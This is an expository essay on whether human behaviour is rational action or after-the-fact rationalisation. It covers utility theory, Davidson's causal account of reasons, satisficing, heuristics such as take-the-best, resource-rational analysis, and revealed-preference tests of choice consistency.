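# Is human behaviour rational action or after-the-fact explanation? Bounded rationality and the limits of behavioural explanation

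## What does it mean to call an action rational, or a reason made up?

Philosophers, psychologists, economists and sociologists ask two questions about the rationality of human behaviour. The first is whether actions result from people's goals and beliefs or from shortcuts, habit and chance. The second is whether the explanations people give of their own actions are true. Economists commonly model people as agents who choose whatever best serves their goals, and in everyday life people ask one another for reasons and mostly believe the answers. Critics in several disciplines have questioned both practices for more than a century.

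The word "rational" means different things in these fields, so two researchers can agree on what a person did and disagree about whether it was rational. The standards behind the word also vary widely in age. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, dates logic to antiquity, probability theory and decision theory to the seventeenth century, and game theory to the early twentieth. The attempt to understand rationality as the adaptive behaviour of agents with limited resources is more recent.

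### Preference and utility

Economists define rationality in terms of preferences, which rank options by how good a person considers them. *Rationality in Economics* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2018) gives the usual definition, that a person is rational if her preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that she can compare any two options, either preferring one or ranking them equally. Transitivity means that if she considers coffee at least as good as tea, and tea at least as good as juice, she also considers coffee at least as good as juice.

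A further condition, continuity, rules out abrupt jumps in the ranking between options that are almost identical. If a person's preferences meet all three conditions, a utility function can represent them. This function gives each option x a score u(x), so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person considers x at least as good as y. A person who maximises utility always takes the highest-scoring option available. Only the order of the scores matters here, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and juice represent the same preferences as scores of 300, 20 and 1.

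Under risk, economists add more axioms, and a gamble's score becomes its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If a coffee kiosk is open on four days out of five, walking to it scores 0.8 × u(coffee) + 0.2 × u(no coffee). The gaps between scores now matter as well as their order, because they determine which risks are worth taking.

This thin definition leaves the content of the goals open. Dhami and al-Nowaihi point out that the options can include what other people receive, so a generous person can be as rational as a selfish one. The definition also leaves open how a person arrives at her choice. Their example is someone who plans her spending over forty years, with two possible levels of income and of spending in each year. If she works backwards from the final year, as the standard solution requires, she may need up to 2⁴⁰ calculations,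 which is more than a trillion. With a horizon of three years the number falls to eight, but people in experiments still do not work backwards. An economist can set this difficulty aside by using an as-if model and claiming only that people behave as though they maximised, not that they calculate.

### Four senses of "rational"

Consistency of choice is only one sense of "rational". Many philosophers are more interested in whether a person's own beliefs and desires cause her actions, as when she buys coffee because she wants to be alert and believes coffee will make her alert. Another sense concerns how she decides. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Weber called action *zweckrational*, rational in its pursuit of ends, when the person weighs the end, the means and the side effects against one another. Finally, an act or a rule may count as rational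 because it succeeds in the environment where the person uses it. This approach goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on decision-makers with limited time, information and computing power.

A commuter buys a coffee at the station kiosk every weekday morning. Given the choice, she has always taken coffee over tea, tea over juice and coffee over juice, so her choices are consistent, though consistency is a property of the set and not of any single purchase. She also has a good reason to buy coffee, because she wants to be alert for a meeting at nine. But suppose that this reason plays no part this morning, and she buys because she sees the kiosk, as she would have done on a day without meetings. Her purchase then fails the causal test. It also fails the test of method, because she has never compared the kiosk with the alternatives. Yet the kiosk may be the cheapest and quickest source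 of coffee on her route, in which case the purchase succeeds in its environment. If her employer then installs a free machine that makes better coffee, the same purchase becomes a poor one, although she has not changed.

A man who wants coffee reads reviews, compares prices and walks to a café that closed last week. His method is sound, and his beliefs and desires caused the walk, but he doesn't get any coffee.

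### Where actions come from

Four sources of behaviour recur in the research: deliberation, heuristics, habit and chance. The commuter deliberates when she compares the kiosks and acts on the comparison. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information, such as joining the shortest queue without looking at what each kiosk sells. A habit is a learned response that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision. Her choice is due to chance if two kiosks are equally good and she goes left on some days and right on others, with nothing in her situation to account for the difference. Economists call such choices stochastic.

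An action can have more than one source. A commuter may think through how to get to work in her first week, then follow the resulting habit for years. The source of an action settles whether it was rational in only two senses, the causal one and the one about method. Habits and rules of thumb can produce consistent choices and good results, and careful thought can produce bad ones.

### Rationalisation and confabulation

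Suppose someone asks the commuter why she bought the coffee, and she replies that she needed to be awake for her meeting. On the facts above, she is rationalising. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) defines rationalisation as acting first and then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. A person confabulates when she sincerely gives a false or ungrounded explanation without knowing that it is one. Her sincerity separates confabulation from lying, and, unlike a rationalisation, her explanation need not make the act look sensible.

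Cushman adds that people often change their real beliefs and desires to match the ones they made up. The commuter who says on Monday that she buys coffee because it helps her in meetings may be buying it for that reason by Friday. Her explanation was false of Monday's purchase but would be true of Friday's, so any test of whether a reason is genuine has to specify which act the reason is supposed to explain.

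Two replies to Cushman dispute the timing of rationalisation. *Antecedent rationalization* (2020) describes people who struggle with an urge and adopt convenient half-beliefs before giving in to it. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) denies that after-the-fact rationalisation is the standard case, and argues that Cushman overlooks the harm rationalisation does. The timing matters because an excuse can help cause an act only if it comes before it.

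An incomplete reason can also be mistaken for an invented one. The philosopher Sandis imagines an advertisement for rum, with beautiful people on a yacht, that moves him to buy a bottle. His reason for buying it is still that the rum is supposedly good, not that he might come to resemble the people on the yacht. A customer who cites the rum's quality and never mentions the yacht has explained what he saw in the purchase, though a psychologist may have wanted to know what made him receptive. The customer's reason is made up only if the rum's supposed quality played no part in what he did.

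An act may or may not serve a person's goals, and her account of it may or may not be true. These are separate questions, and all four combinations occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a related distinction between reasons that justify an act to a well-informed, impartial observer and reasons that guided the person who acted.

| | Her account is true | Her account is false |
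|---|---|---|
| **The purchase serves her goals** | She compares the kiosk with the office machine, finds the kiosk quicker, and says that she bought there to save time. | Habit takes her to the kiosk, which happens to be the quickest place to buy. She says that she chose it for its beans. |
| **The purchase does not serve her goals** | She says, correctly, that she bought out of habit and forgot the better, free machine upstairs. | Habit takes her to the kiosk late in the day, and the coffee ruins her sleep. She says that she wanted it for an evening's reading, which had not crossed her mind. |

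People most easily forget the top right cell. An experimenter can prove that the commuter did not choose the kiosk for its beans without learning whether she should have gone somewhere else.

### Weber, Pareto, Jones and Davidson

Weber built his sociology around rational action but doubted that people often act rationally. He wrote that in the great majority of cases people act from impulse or habit, in a state of "inarticulate half-consciousness" about the meaning of what they do. He started from the rational case because it was convenient. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, he would first work out what traders would have done if they had acted rationally, then attribute the difference to emotion. He insisted that using this method did not mean believing that reason predominates in human life. He also warned that a person's conscious motives can hide the real ones even from himself,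 so an explanation that makes perfect sense of an act remains a hypothesis until someone checks it against events.

Vilfredo Pareto came to the problem from economics. Shapiro (2023), in *Residues and Derivations*, notes that Pareto had already recognised in his *Manual of Political Economy* of 1906 that models of ordered preferences left out the "non-logical" behaviour he observed in social and political life. That behaviour became the main subject of Pareto's *Mind & Society* (1916). He defined an act as logical if both the person acting and observers who know more see it as a suitable means to its end. He classed most of the actions that economists study as logical. Greek sailors rowed and also sacrificed to Poseidon for a safe voyage. They considered both equally logical means of navigation, but only the rowing meets Pareto's definition. Non-logical acts can still be useful. The poet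 Hesiod told people not to foul springs, and the rule protected them from contagion whether or not he knew it.

According to Pareto, people "paint a varnish of logic" over their non-logical acts. He sketched this as a triangle in which a state of mind, A, produces both an act, B, and a theory, C. People then mistake the theory for the cause of the act. For example, a man's horror of murder both keeps him from murdering and leads him to say that the gods punish murderers. But Pareto thought the theory sometimes influences the act too. If a man's urge to do something has a strength of 10, his aversion to it a strength of 4, and his fear of divine punishment a strength of 7, neither the aversion nor the fear would stop him alone, but together they outweigh the urge. His explanation that he was afraid of the gods is then partly true, so it can't be classed simply as real or invented.

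Ernest Jones, a British physician and follower of Sigmund Freud, went further. He read a paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in 1908, and Freud (1929), in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, credited him with both the concept of rationalisation and the term. Jones (1913), in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, maintained that "the large majority of mental processes in a normal person" arise from sources the person does not suspect. One of his cases is a man from a Baptist family who examines the evidence for Baptism and finds it overwhelming, although the same arguments do not persuade a man from a Catholic family.

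His best example comes from medicine. For centuries, doctors treated hysteria with valerian, on the theory that its foul smell would drive a wandering womb back into place. Their successors abandoned the theory but kept the drug, calling it an "antispasmodic" and sometimes coating it in sugar to hide the taste. When a practice stays the same while the reason given for it changes completely, that reason is unlikely to be what sustains it.

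No count supports the "large majority", though, and Jones's test for a hidden motive is too easily met. If a person thought an act too obvious to need explaining and resisted enquiry into it, Jones saw grounds to suspect a concealed and unwelcome cause. By that standard, denying a hidden motive counts as evidence of one, and someone whose explanation was true would have trouble showing that it was.

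The most influential account of what makes a stated reason the real one comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the opening essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson uses "rationalization" for any explanation of an act by the agent's reasons, without implying that the reasons are false. Such an explanation depends on a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. In his example, he flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. He performs only one act, but his reason explains why he turned on the light, not why he alerted the prowler.

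Davidson's central argument starts from the point that a person can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without doing it because of that reason, as in the example of the commuter's nine o'clock meeting. Philosophers influenced by the later Wittgenstein had held that reasons explain an act by placing it in an intelligible pattern, as when someone describes a driver's raised arm as a signal. Davidson replied that the pattern fits equally well whether or not the driver raised his arm in order to signal. He concluded that the pattern cannot explain why the driver raised his arm, but a causal connection between the reason and the act can. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later study of the debate, credits him with demolishing the earlier consensus and describes the causal view as now dominant.

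On the causal view, a reason is made up if it would have made the act sensible but did not cause it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains a remaining difficulty with Davidson's own example. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. To act for a reason, then, the reason must cause the act in the right way, which is hard to specify.

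### Two strong claims

The strongest case for rational action is that nearly all behaviour is goal-directed. Davidson lends this some support by suggesting that when people say they did something "for no reason", they mean they had no further reason besides wanting to do it. But if any want counts as a goal, and observers infer the want from the act, no behaviour could count against the claim. To be worth testing, the claim needs goals that can be identified without looking at the act in question, or at least a single set of goals that fits a person's choices over time. According to Dhami and al-Nowaihi, economists widely agree that their assumption of rationality is plausible, and have typically defended it for its plausibility and convenience when they should have looked to the evidence.

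Jones came close to claiming that people invent nearly all the reasons they give. Davidson thought the reverse. In a passage that Speaks quotes, he allows that people may discover they were wrong about their reasons, but only "on rare occasions". Neither man could measure how often the reasons people give are wrong, because that requires independent knowledge of what caused the act. So psychologists later designed experiments in which they controlled the cause themselves and then asked people to explain what they had done.

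Both strong claims could be true. They would both hold if people's habits served them well and people sincerely gave false explanations of those habits, provided that serving a goal is enough to make an act goal-directed. Davidson's stricter standard also requires the goal to help cause the act. On that standard, a false explanation would leave open whether the person had acted on some other goal that they did not mention.

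## How do people decide when they cannot work out the best choice?

A goal can help cause an act even if the person never worked out the best way to reach it. Maximising models assume people make the best available choice, but in most real decisions nobody can calculate what that is. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a simpler way of choosing that people could carry out.

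### Satisficing

To maximise fully, a person needs to know every option, every outcome each option could lead to, and the probability of each outcome. They also need to rank all the outcomes on one scale, so that a job's salary, climate and prestige reduce to a single number. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. Even in chess, where the rules are known and chance plays no part, he estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a game. When he looked only for a clearly good move in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

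Looking for a good move instead of the best one is an example of satisficing. The person sets an aspiration level, which is the least she will settle for, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Simon pointed out that offers often arrive in sequence and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before he sees the next, so he may not be able to compare an offer of $16,000 with a better one of $25,000.

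Suppose a seller receives one offer a day for four days. Each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and she must take whatever comes on the fourth day. To find the best policy, she has to work backwards. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the third day she should refuse anything lower. Half the time she will then sell on the third day, for $17,000 on average, and otherwise she will wait and get $15,000 on average. The overall average is $16,000, which is the least she should accept on the second day. The same reasoning gives a minimum of $16,500 for the first day, and this policy earns her $16,875 on average.

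Simon derived the general rule in an appendix. Each day, the seller's best acceptance price equals what she can expect to get if she refuses today and acts optimally afterwards. To apply the rule, she needs the probability of every offer on every later day, but real sellers don't know these probabilities.

A satisficer who holds out for $15,000 until the last day can expect $16,750, only $125 less than the best policy. Someone who takes the first offer can expect $15,000. But the satisficer's success depends on her aspiration level. If she holds out for $20,000, she refuses everything until the fourth day and does no better than someone who takes the first offer.

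Experience can correct a badly chosen aspiration level. Simon suggested that aspirations fall when acceptable options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. The seller who wants $20,000 gets an offer of $14,000 and lowers her demand to $18,000. The next day she refuses $16,000 but then lowers her demand to that amount, and on the third day she accepts an offer at that price. A builder with several identical houses who asks for $15,000 for one and gets $18,000 within the hour will probably ask for more for the next. Neither calculates a probability, and either could look for more buyers instead of changing the price. Simon described people who widen their search this way as more persistent.

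Simon acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He relied on common experience of how people choose, and he allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind. His argument makes it implausible that people fully maximise when they make complex decisions, but it does not show how often they satisfice. It also affects which explanations are true. The seller would be right to say that she took $16,000 because it was enough, but not that she took it because it was the best price available, since she never made that comparison.

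### Heuristics as sources of error

Satisficing is one heuristic among many. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began using heuristics to explain why people make systematic mistakes. People who use the availability heuristic judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind, so they will overestimate the danger of flying after they see footage of a crash. People who use the representativeness heuristic judge by resemblance to a typical case, and can overlook how rare that case is.

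In one of their problems, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. So when he says "Blue", the chance that he is right is 12 in 29, or about 41%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, several hundred people answered versions of this question, and their most common answer was 80%, which matches the witness's accuracy but ignores how few cabs are Blue.

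Later experiments showed that such errors depend partly on how researchers present the problem. Kahneman and Tversky had also asked people to judge from a short description whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer, after telling them how many of each were in the group. People mostly ignored the numbers. When other researchers let participants draw the descriptions blindly from an urn, so that they could see the selection was random, they no longer ignored the numbers.

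In another problem, people read about Linda, a politically active former student, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error rate fell from 77% to 27% when people judged which was more frequent instead of which was more probable. Many people had apparently not read "probable" in its mathematical sense. But more than a quarter still made the error, so the wording does not fully explain it.

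### Heuristics as tools

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that the accuracy of a heuristic depends on the environment in which someone uses it, and they reject the idea that heuristics are poor substitutes for proper calculation. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball player running to catch a high ball. The biologist Richard Dawkins had written that such a player behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Experiments suggest that players use simpler rules. Under one such rule, the player fixes his gaze on the ball and adjusts his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This takes him to where the ball comes down without his having to estimate its speed, its spin or the wind. An as-if model based on the equations could predict where he ends up and still be wrong about how he gets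 there.

People can also use heuristics consciously. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 deliberately used the same rule to judge that they could not reach a runway, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Kahneman and Tversky disagree with Gigerenzer about what counts as rational, although they replied that the dispute was mostly about terminology. They compare people's answers with the laws of logic and probability, while Gigerenzer asks whether a method succeeds where people use it. By his standard, the cab problem shows little until someone establishes how often people face problems of that form and how much their answers harm them.

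### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer's group made their claim testable by writing heuristics as exact procedures. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced one called take-the-best for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are facts that tend to go with a larger population, such as having a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is the proportion of pairs in which the city with the cue is larger, counting only pairs where the other city lacks it. The football cue has a validity of 0.87.

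If a person has heard of only one of the two cities, she picks that one. If she has heard of both, she checks the cues in order of validity, stops at the first on which the cities differ, and picks the city that this cue favours. The table gives the five most valid cues for six cities, with their populations in the early 1990s.

| Cue (validity) | Düsseldorf | Bremen | Hamburg | Cologne | Essen | Dortmund |
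|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital (1.00) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Exposition site (0.91) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team (0.87) | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line (0.78) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital (0.77) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Population | 575,794 | 551,219 | 1,652,363 | 953,551 | 626,973 | 599,055 |

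The person first compares Düsseldorf and Bremen. Neither is the national capital, so that cue does not help. Düsseldorf has been an exposition site and Bremen has not, so she stops there and correctly picks Düsseldorf. She never considers Bremen's football team, which would have favoured Bremen. For Hamburg and Cologne, the first four cues are tied and the fifth favours Hamburg, which is also correct. For Essen and Dortmund, she wrongly picks Dortmund because of the football cue.

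Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on simulated people who knew different amounts about Germany's 83 largest cities. They compared it with several methods that combine all the cues, including multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for each cue. Take-the-best gave the right answer 65.8% of the time on average and regression 65.7%, although the researchers had used the cities' actual populations to set the regression's weights. Take-the-best needed fewer than six of a possible twenty pieces of information per pair of cities.

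Predicting new data is a harder test. Gigerenzer's group took 20 data sets on subjects ranging from biology to economics, fitted the methods to half of each set and tested them on the other half. Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best predicted the second half more accurately, using an average of 2.4 cues to regression's 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking experienced decision theorists to guess the result beforehand. The theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and none expected it to do better.

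### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation comes from statistics. When someone learns a pattern from a limited sample and uses it to predict new cases, the expected squared error has three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average answer over many possible samples. Variance is how much the answer changes from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

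Suppose the true average temperature on some date is 10 degrees, and two methods each estimate it from three different samples. A flexible method gives 6, 10 and 14. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is about 10.7. A rigid method gives 11, 12 and 13. Its bias is 2, which adds 4 to the error when squared, but its variance is only about 0.7. Leaving noise aside, the rigid method's total error is about 4.7, less than half the flexible method's 10.7.

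Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same effect when they fitted curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the days in the sample better. But a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days, because the most flexible curves had also fitted chance variation in the sample.

Regression is flexible in this sense because it estimates a weight for every cue and allows for overlap between cues. With few observations, those estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Take-the-best ignores the overlap, so it has fewer estimates to get wrong. In some environments, though, ignoring overlap makes predictions worse. In an artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, take-the-best had no bias but was still less accurate than a version that allowed for overlap. The formula applies to squared errors, but the question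 of which city is larger has only right and wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that bias and variance do not simply add up for such answers.

Critics also point out that someone has to put the cues in order first. With nine cues and 3,403 possible pairs of cities, a full check takes 30,627 comparisons, which is a lot for a method meant to be frugal. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein had also tested a version that checks cues in random order, and it was right only 1.1 percentage points less often. At least for German cities, the method keeps most of its accuracy without the ordering.

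A more serious limitation is that these contests took place between computer programs. They show that a person who used take-the-best would often do well, but they don't show that people use it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed that people do for their test. They had better behavioural evidence for the first step, choosing the city one has heard of. In experiments, this rule predicted between 90% and 100% of individual participants' choices, even when the experimenters had taught them facts that favoured the other city. Other experiments have tested whether people can report which rule they followed.

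### Counting the cost of thinking

The statistician Leonard Savage noticed an odd consequence of expected utility theory. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π ought, according to the theory, to calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, avoid this by including the cost of thinking in the problem. They define the best way of thinking, h, as the one that maximises

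E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h]

The first term is the expected utility of the result this way of thinking leads to. The second is the expected utility the person gives up by spending time and mental effort on it instead of on other decisions. The comparison covers only methods that a human brain can carry out.

Suppose a woman is choosing a film from a long list. Her enjoyment of any film is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 points. She can find out exactly how much she would enjoy a film by reading about it, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 8 points of enjoyment.

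| Way of choosing | Expected enjoyment | Expected cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a film without reading about it | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Read about three and take the best | 75 | 24 | 51 |
| Read about ten and take the best | 91 | 80 | 11 |
| Take the first that scores at least 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Satisficing, in the last row, gives the best result. Each film has a 40% chance of reaching 60 points, so she reads about two and a half films on average, and those that pass average 80 points. The best aspiration level is 60 because, once she has found a film worth 60, the next has a 40% chance of beating it, by 20 points on average. The expected gain is therefore 8 points, exactly the deduction for reading about another film. If the deduction were only 2 points, the best level would rise to 80. If it were more than 12.5, she would do best to pick a film without reading anything.

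Simon had presented satisficing as what people do when they cannot optimise, but in this example it is the optimal procedure once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Lieder and Griffiths cite a similar result by the economist Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who proved that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for certain problems in which getting information takes time or effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument does not depend on the effort involved. Where take-the-best predicts better than regression, a person should prefer it even if thinking takes no time or effort. In those cases, it does better on both parts of the formula.

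A related theory in economics, rational inattention, began with the work of Christopher Sims. It assumes that people have limited attention and allocate it as well as possible. This could explain why consumers keep spending while their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free.

The theory also explains why adding a new option can make people more likely to choose an old one, which seems irrational. Suppose a café always has a decent sandwich and a soup that is good on some days and poor on others. A customer who finds it too much trouble to read the daily board always orders the sandwich. The café then adds a curry that is superb on days when the soup is poor and awful on days when it is good. Now the board is worth reading, and when the soup is good she orders it, which she never did before.

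### Two objections

Choosing the best way of thinking also takes thought. If the woman had to work out the table above before picking a film, she should first ask whether that was worth the effort. Answering that question would take effort too, so she should ask whether it was worth answering, and so on with no obvious end. Savage suspected that any theory that took the effort of thinking into account would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

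Lieder and Griffiths reply that people do not solve this problem themselves. Evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it for them, so they already have a suitable heuristic when the decision arises. The woman can reach a level of about 60 by adjusting her standards over many evenings, much as Simon's seller adjusts her price. This reply stops the regress but weakens the claim that people think optimally. Evolution and learning are themselves limited, so people's heuristics will not be perfect, as Lieder and Griffiths accept. Their account is least convincing for rare or new decisions, such as selling a house for the first time, because a person has had little chance to learn.

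The other objection is that a researcher can make any behaviour look rational by assuming the right costs. If the woman settles for films worth 70, the researcher can infer that reading about a film costs her 4.5 points. If she holds out for 80, the inferred cost is 2 points. Since nobody has measured the cost separately, neither choice could count against the theory.

These costs can't explain every choice, however. If she reads about a film, finds that it is worth 40 and watches it anyway, no cost of reading explains her choice, because she could have expected 50 from a film she knew nothing about. A researcher could still explain it by adding another cost, such as a dislike of surprises, so it is better to fix the costs before looking at the choices. If an experimenter then makes reading about films quicker, the model predicts that the woman will become more demanding, and this prediction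 could turn out to be wrong.

Lieder and Griffiths recommend a cycle of this kind, in which researchers derive the best procedure from assumed costs, compare it with behaviour and then revise the assumptions. The objection applies to the revision step, because a researcher could keep revising until the model fits. But Lieder and Griffiths allow researchers to stop while people still fall well short of the model, provided the assumed limits are realistic.

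People have failed such a test in experiments on perception. Participants judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and they earn more for giving more correct answers in the time available. Researchers can use these rewards to calculate when a person should stop watching and answer. Participants watched for too long by this standard, although psychologists have often concluded that people think too little and decide too quickly.

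## Do people's choices fit any consistent goal?

In the dot experiments, researchers could work out the best choice because they had set the rewards themselves, but a shopper sets her own goals and may never state them. Since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, economists have instead asked whether any stable goal would fit her choices. If none would, she can't be maximising the same thing each time.

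### Revealed preference

In March, rice costs $1 a kilo and fish costs $2, and a shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of fish. In April, rice costs $2 and fish $1, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of fish. She spends $10 each month, but the other month's basket would have cost her only $8 at that month's prices.

When a person chooses one basket although she could have afforded another, economists infer that she likes her choice at least as much as the other, and they call this ranking her revealed preference. If the other basket was cheaper, she must like her choice more, because she could have bought the other one and spent the change on extra food. So the shopper's March purchase reveals that she prefers March's basket, and her April purchase reveals that she prefers April's, but no utility function can score each basket above the other.

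The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. Let pᵗ be the prices on occasion t and xᵗ the basket the person bought. Then pᵗ·xᵗ is what she spent, and pᵗ·xˢ is what the basket from another occasion, s, would have cost her. Her choice xᵗ is directly revealed preferred to xˢ if pᵗ·xˢ ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ. It is also revealed preferred to any basket it reaches through a chain of such comparisons. Her choices satisfy GARP if, for every pair of occasions,

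xᵗ revealed preferred to xˢ implies pˢ·xᵗ ≥ pˢ·xˢ

This means she never buys a basket when another that she has revealed to be at least as good costs less. Chains of choices matter only when there are three or more goods. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that with two goods, a person whose choices contain no contradictory pair has no contradictions in longer chains either.

Any utility maximiser who always wants more will pass this test. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a person's choices pass, some continuous and increasing utility function fits all of them. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, set out the proof. It turns on finding a utility level φ for each basket and a positive value λ for an extra dollar on each occasion, such that for every pair of occasions

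φˢ ≤ φᵗ + λᵗ(pᵗ·xˢ − pᵗ·xᵗ)

For the rice and fish shopper, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions. The March and April baskets would each need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

Suppose she had instead bought 4 kilos of rice and 3 of fish in March, and 3 of rice and 4 of fish in April. Each basket costs $10 when she buys it and would have cost $11 in the other month, so her choices pass. One utility function that fits them is

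u(rice, fish) = the smaller of (rice + 2 × fish) and (2 × rice + fish)

The two expressions are the basket's cost at March's and April's prices. Any basket she could afford in either month scores at most 10, and both baskets she bought score exactly 10. The function fits her choices even if she never thought about food this way, so it is an as-if model.

### Measuring how far choices fall short

A single inconsistent choice is enough to fail GARP, so economists usually report an efficiency index, also due to Afriat, which runs from 0 to 1. They pick a number e and count a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that would have cost at most e times what the person spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear.

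If e is 0.9, the limit for the rice and fish shopper is $9. Each month's alternative cost $8, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the limit is $8, and neither alternative costs less than that. The pair is then no longer a contradiction under GARP, so her index is 0.8. Polisson and Quah interpret the shortfall from 1 as waste. An index of 0.8 means that, whatever her utility function, in at least one month she could have done as well for about 20% less.

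A trader could in principle collect this waste by buying each basket in the month when it costs $8 and selling it to her in the month when she pays $10 for it. He would make $4 out of the $20 she spends.

### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts 25 times, and the exchange rate between the accounts varied from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, with equal chances, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account.

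The average index was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's contradictions. The average was 0.954 in an earlier version with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, the largest gap was between age groups, with older people scoring 5.1 percentage points below younger ones. People on low incomes scored 3.3 points below people on high incomes.

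Choices can satisfy GARP by fitting any consistent goal, even a strange one. A participant who put every point in the first account in every round would have an index of 1, because her choices maximise the number of points in that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the second account offered more points, she could have chosen it and had the same chance of winning a larger number.

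To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each one, swapping the prices and the points between accounts. If rice and fish were the two accounts, the shopper's April purchase would be the mirror image of her March purchase. Her March choice alone would then produce a contradiction, because she took more of the pricier account when swapping the two amounts would have given her the same chances for $2 less. With the mirror images included, the average index fell to 0.733.

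Expected utility is a much stricter standard than GARP. Echenique, Imai and Saito analysed three large experiments and found many people whose choices fit some utility function but not expected utility. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports on three online surveys, including the Dutch study, in which only five of more than 3,000 people made choices that fit expected utility exactly.

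Choi and colleagues also compared the index with household wealth, using the score of whoever handled the family's finances. In their main sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, after they controlled for income, education, occupation and family structure. The association barely changed when they added past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. A three-question reasoning test also predicted wealth, but the index still predicted it when they included both.

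Choi and colleagues concluded that the index captures an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life. The controls make some other explanations less likely, but they don't show which way the link runs, since managing money may itself teach people to make consistent trade-offs. The stricter index, with the mirror images, predicted no additional wealth, which is odd because people who avoid plainly inferior choices should be richer if good decisions build wealth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the stricter index is a noisier measure of the same ability.

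### The same people in an experiment and a supermarket

If consistency is a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They started with 6,144 members who had bought both meat and vegetables every month in 2019 and 2020, and recruited 1,055 of them for an experiment at a nearby store.

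In the experiment, each person divided 100 tokens between two accounts in 22 rounds, much as the Dutch participants had done. For the supermarket, the researchers added up the kilos of meat and of vegetables each person bought in each of the 24 months, and calculated the average price she faced for each food. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket.

The averages nearly matched, but a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. The correlation was −0.01, where 1 would mean the two scores ranked people identically. Three other measures of consistency gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. With more than a thousand people, even a correlation of 0.1 would very likely have shown up.

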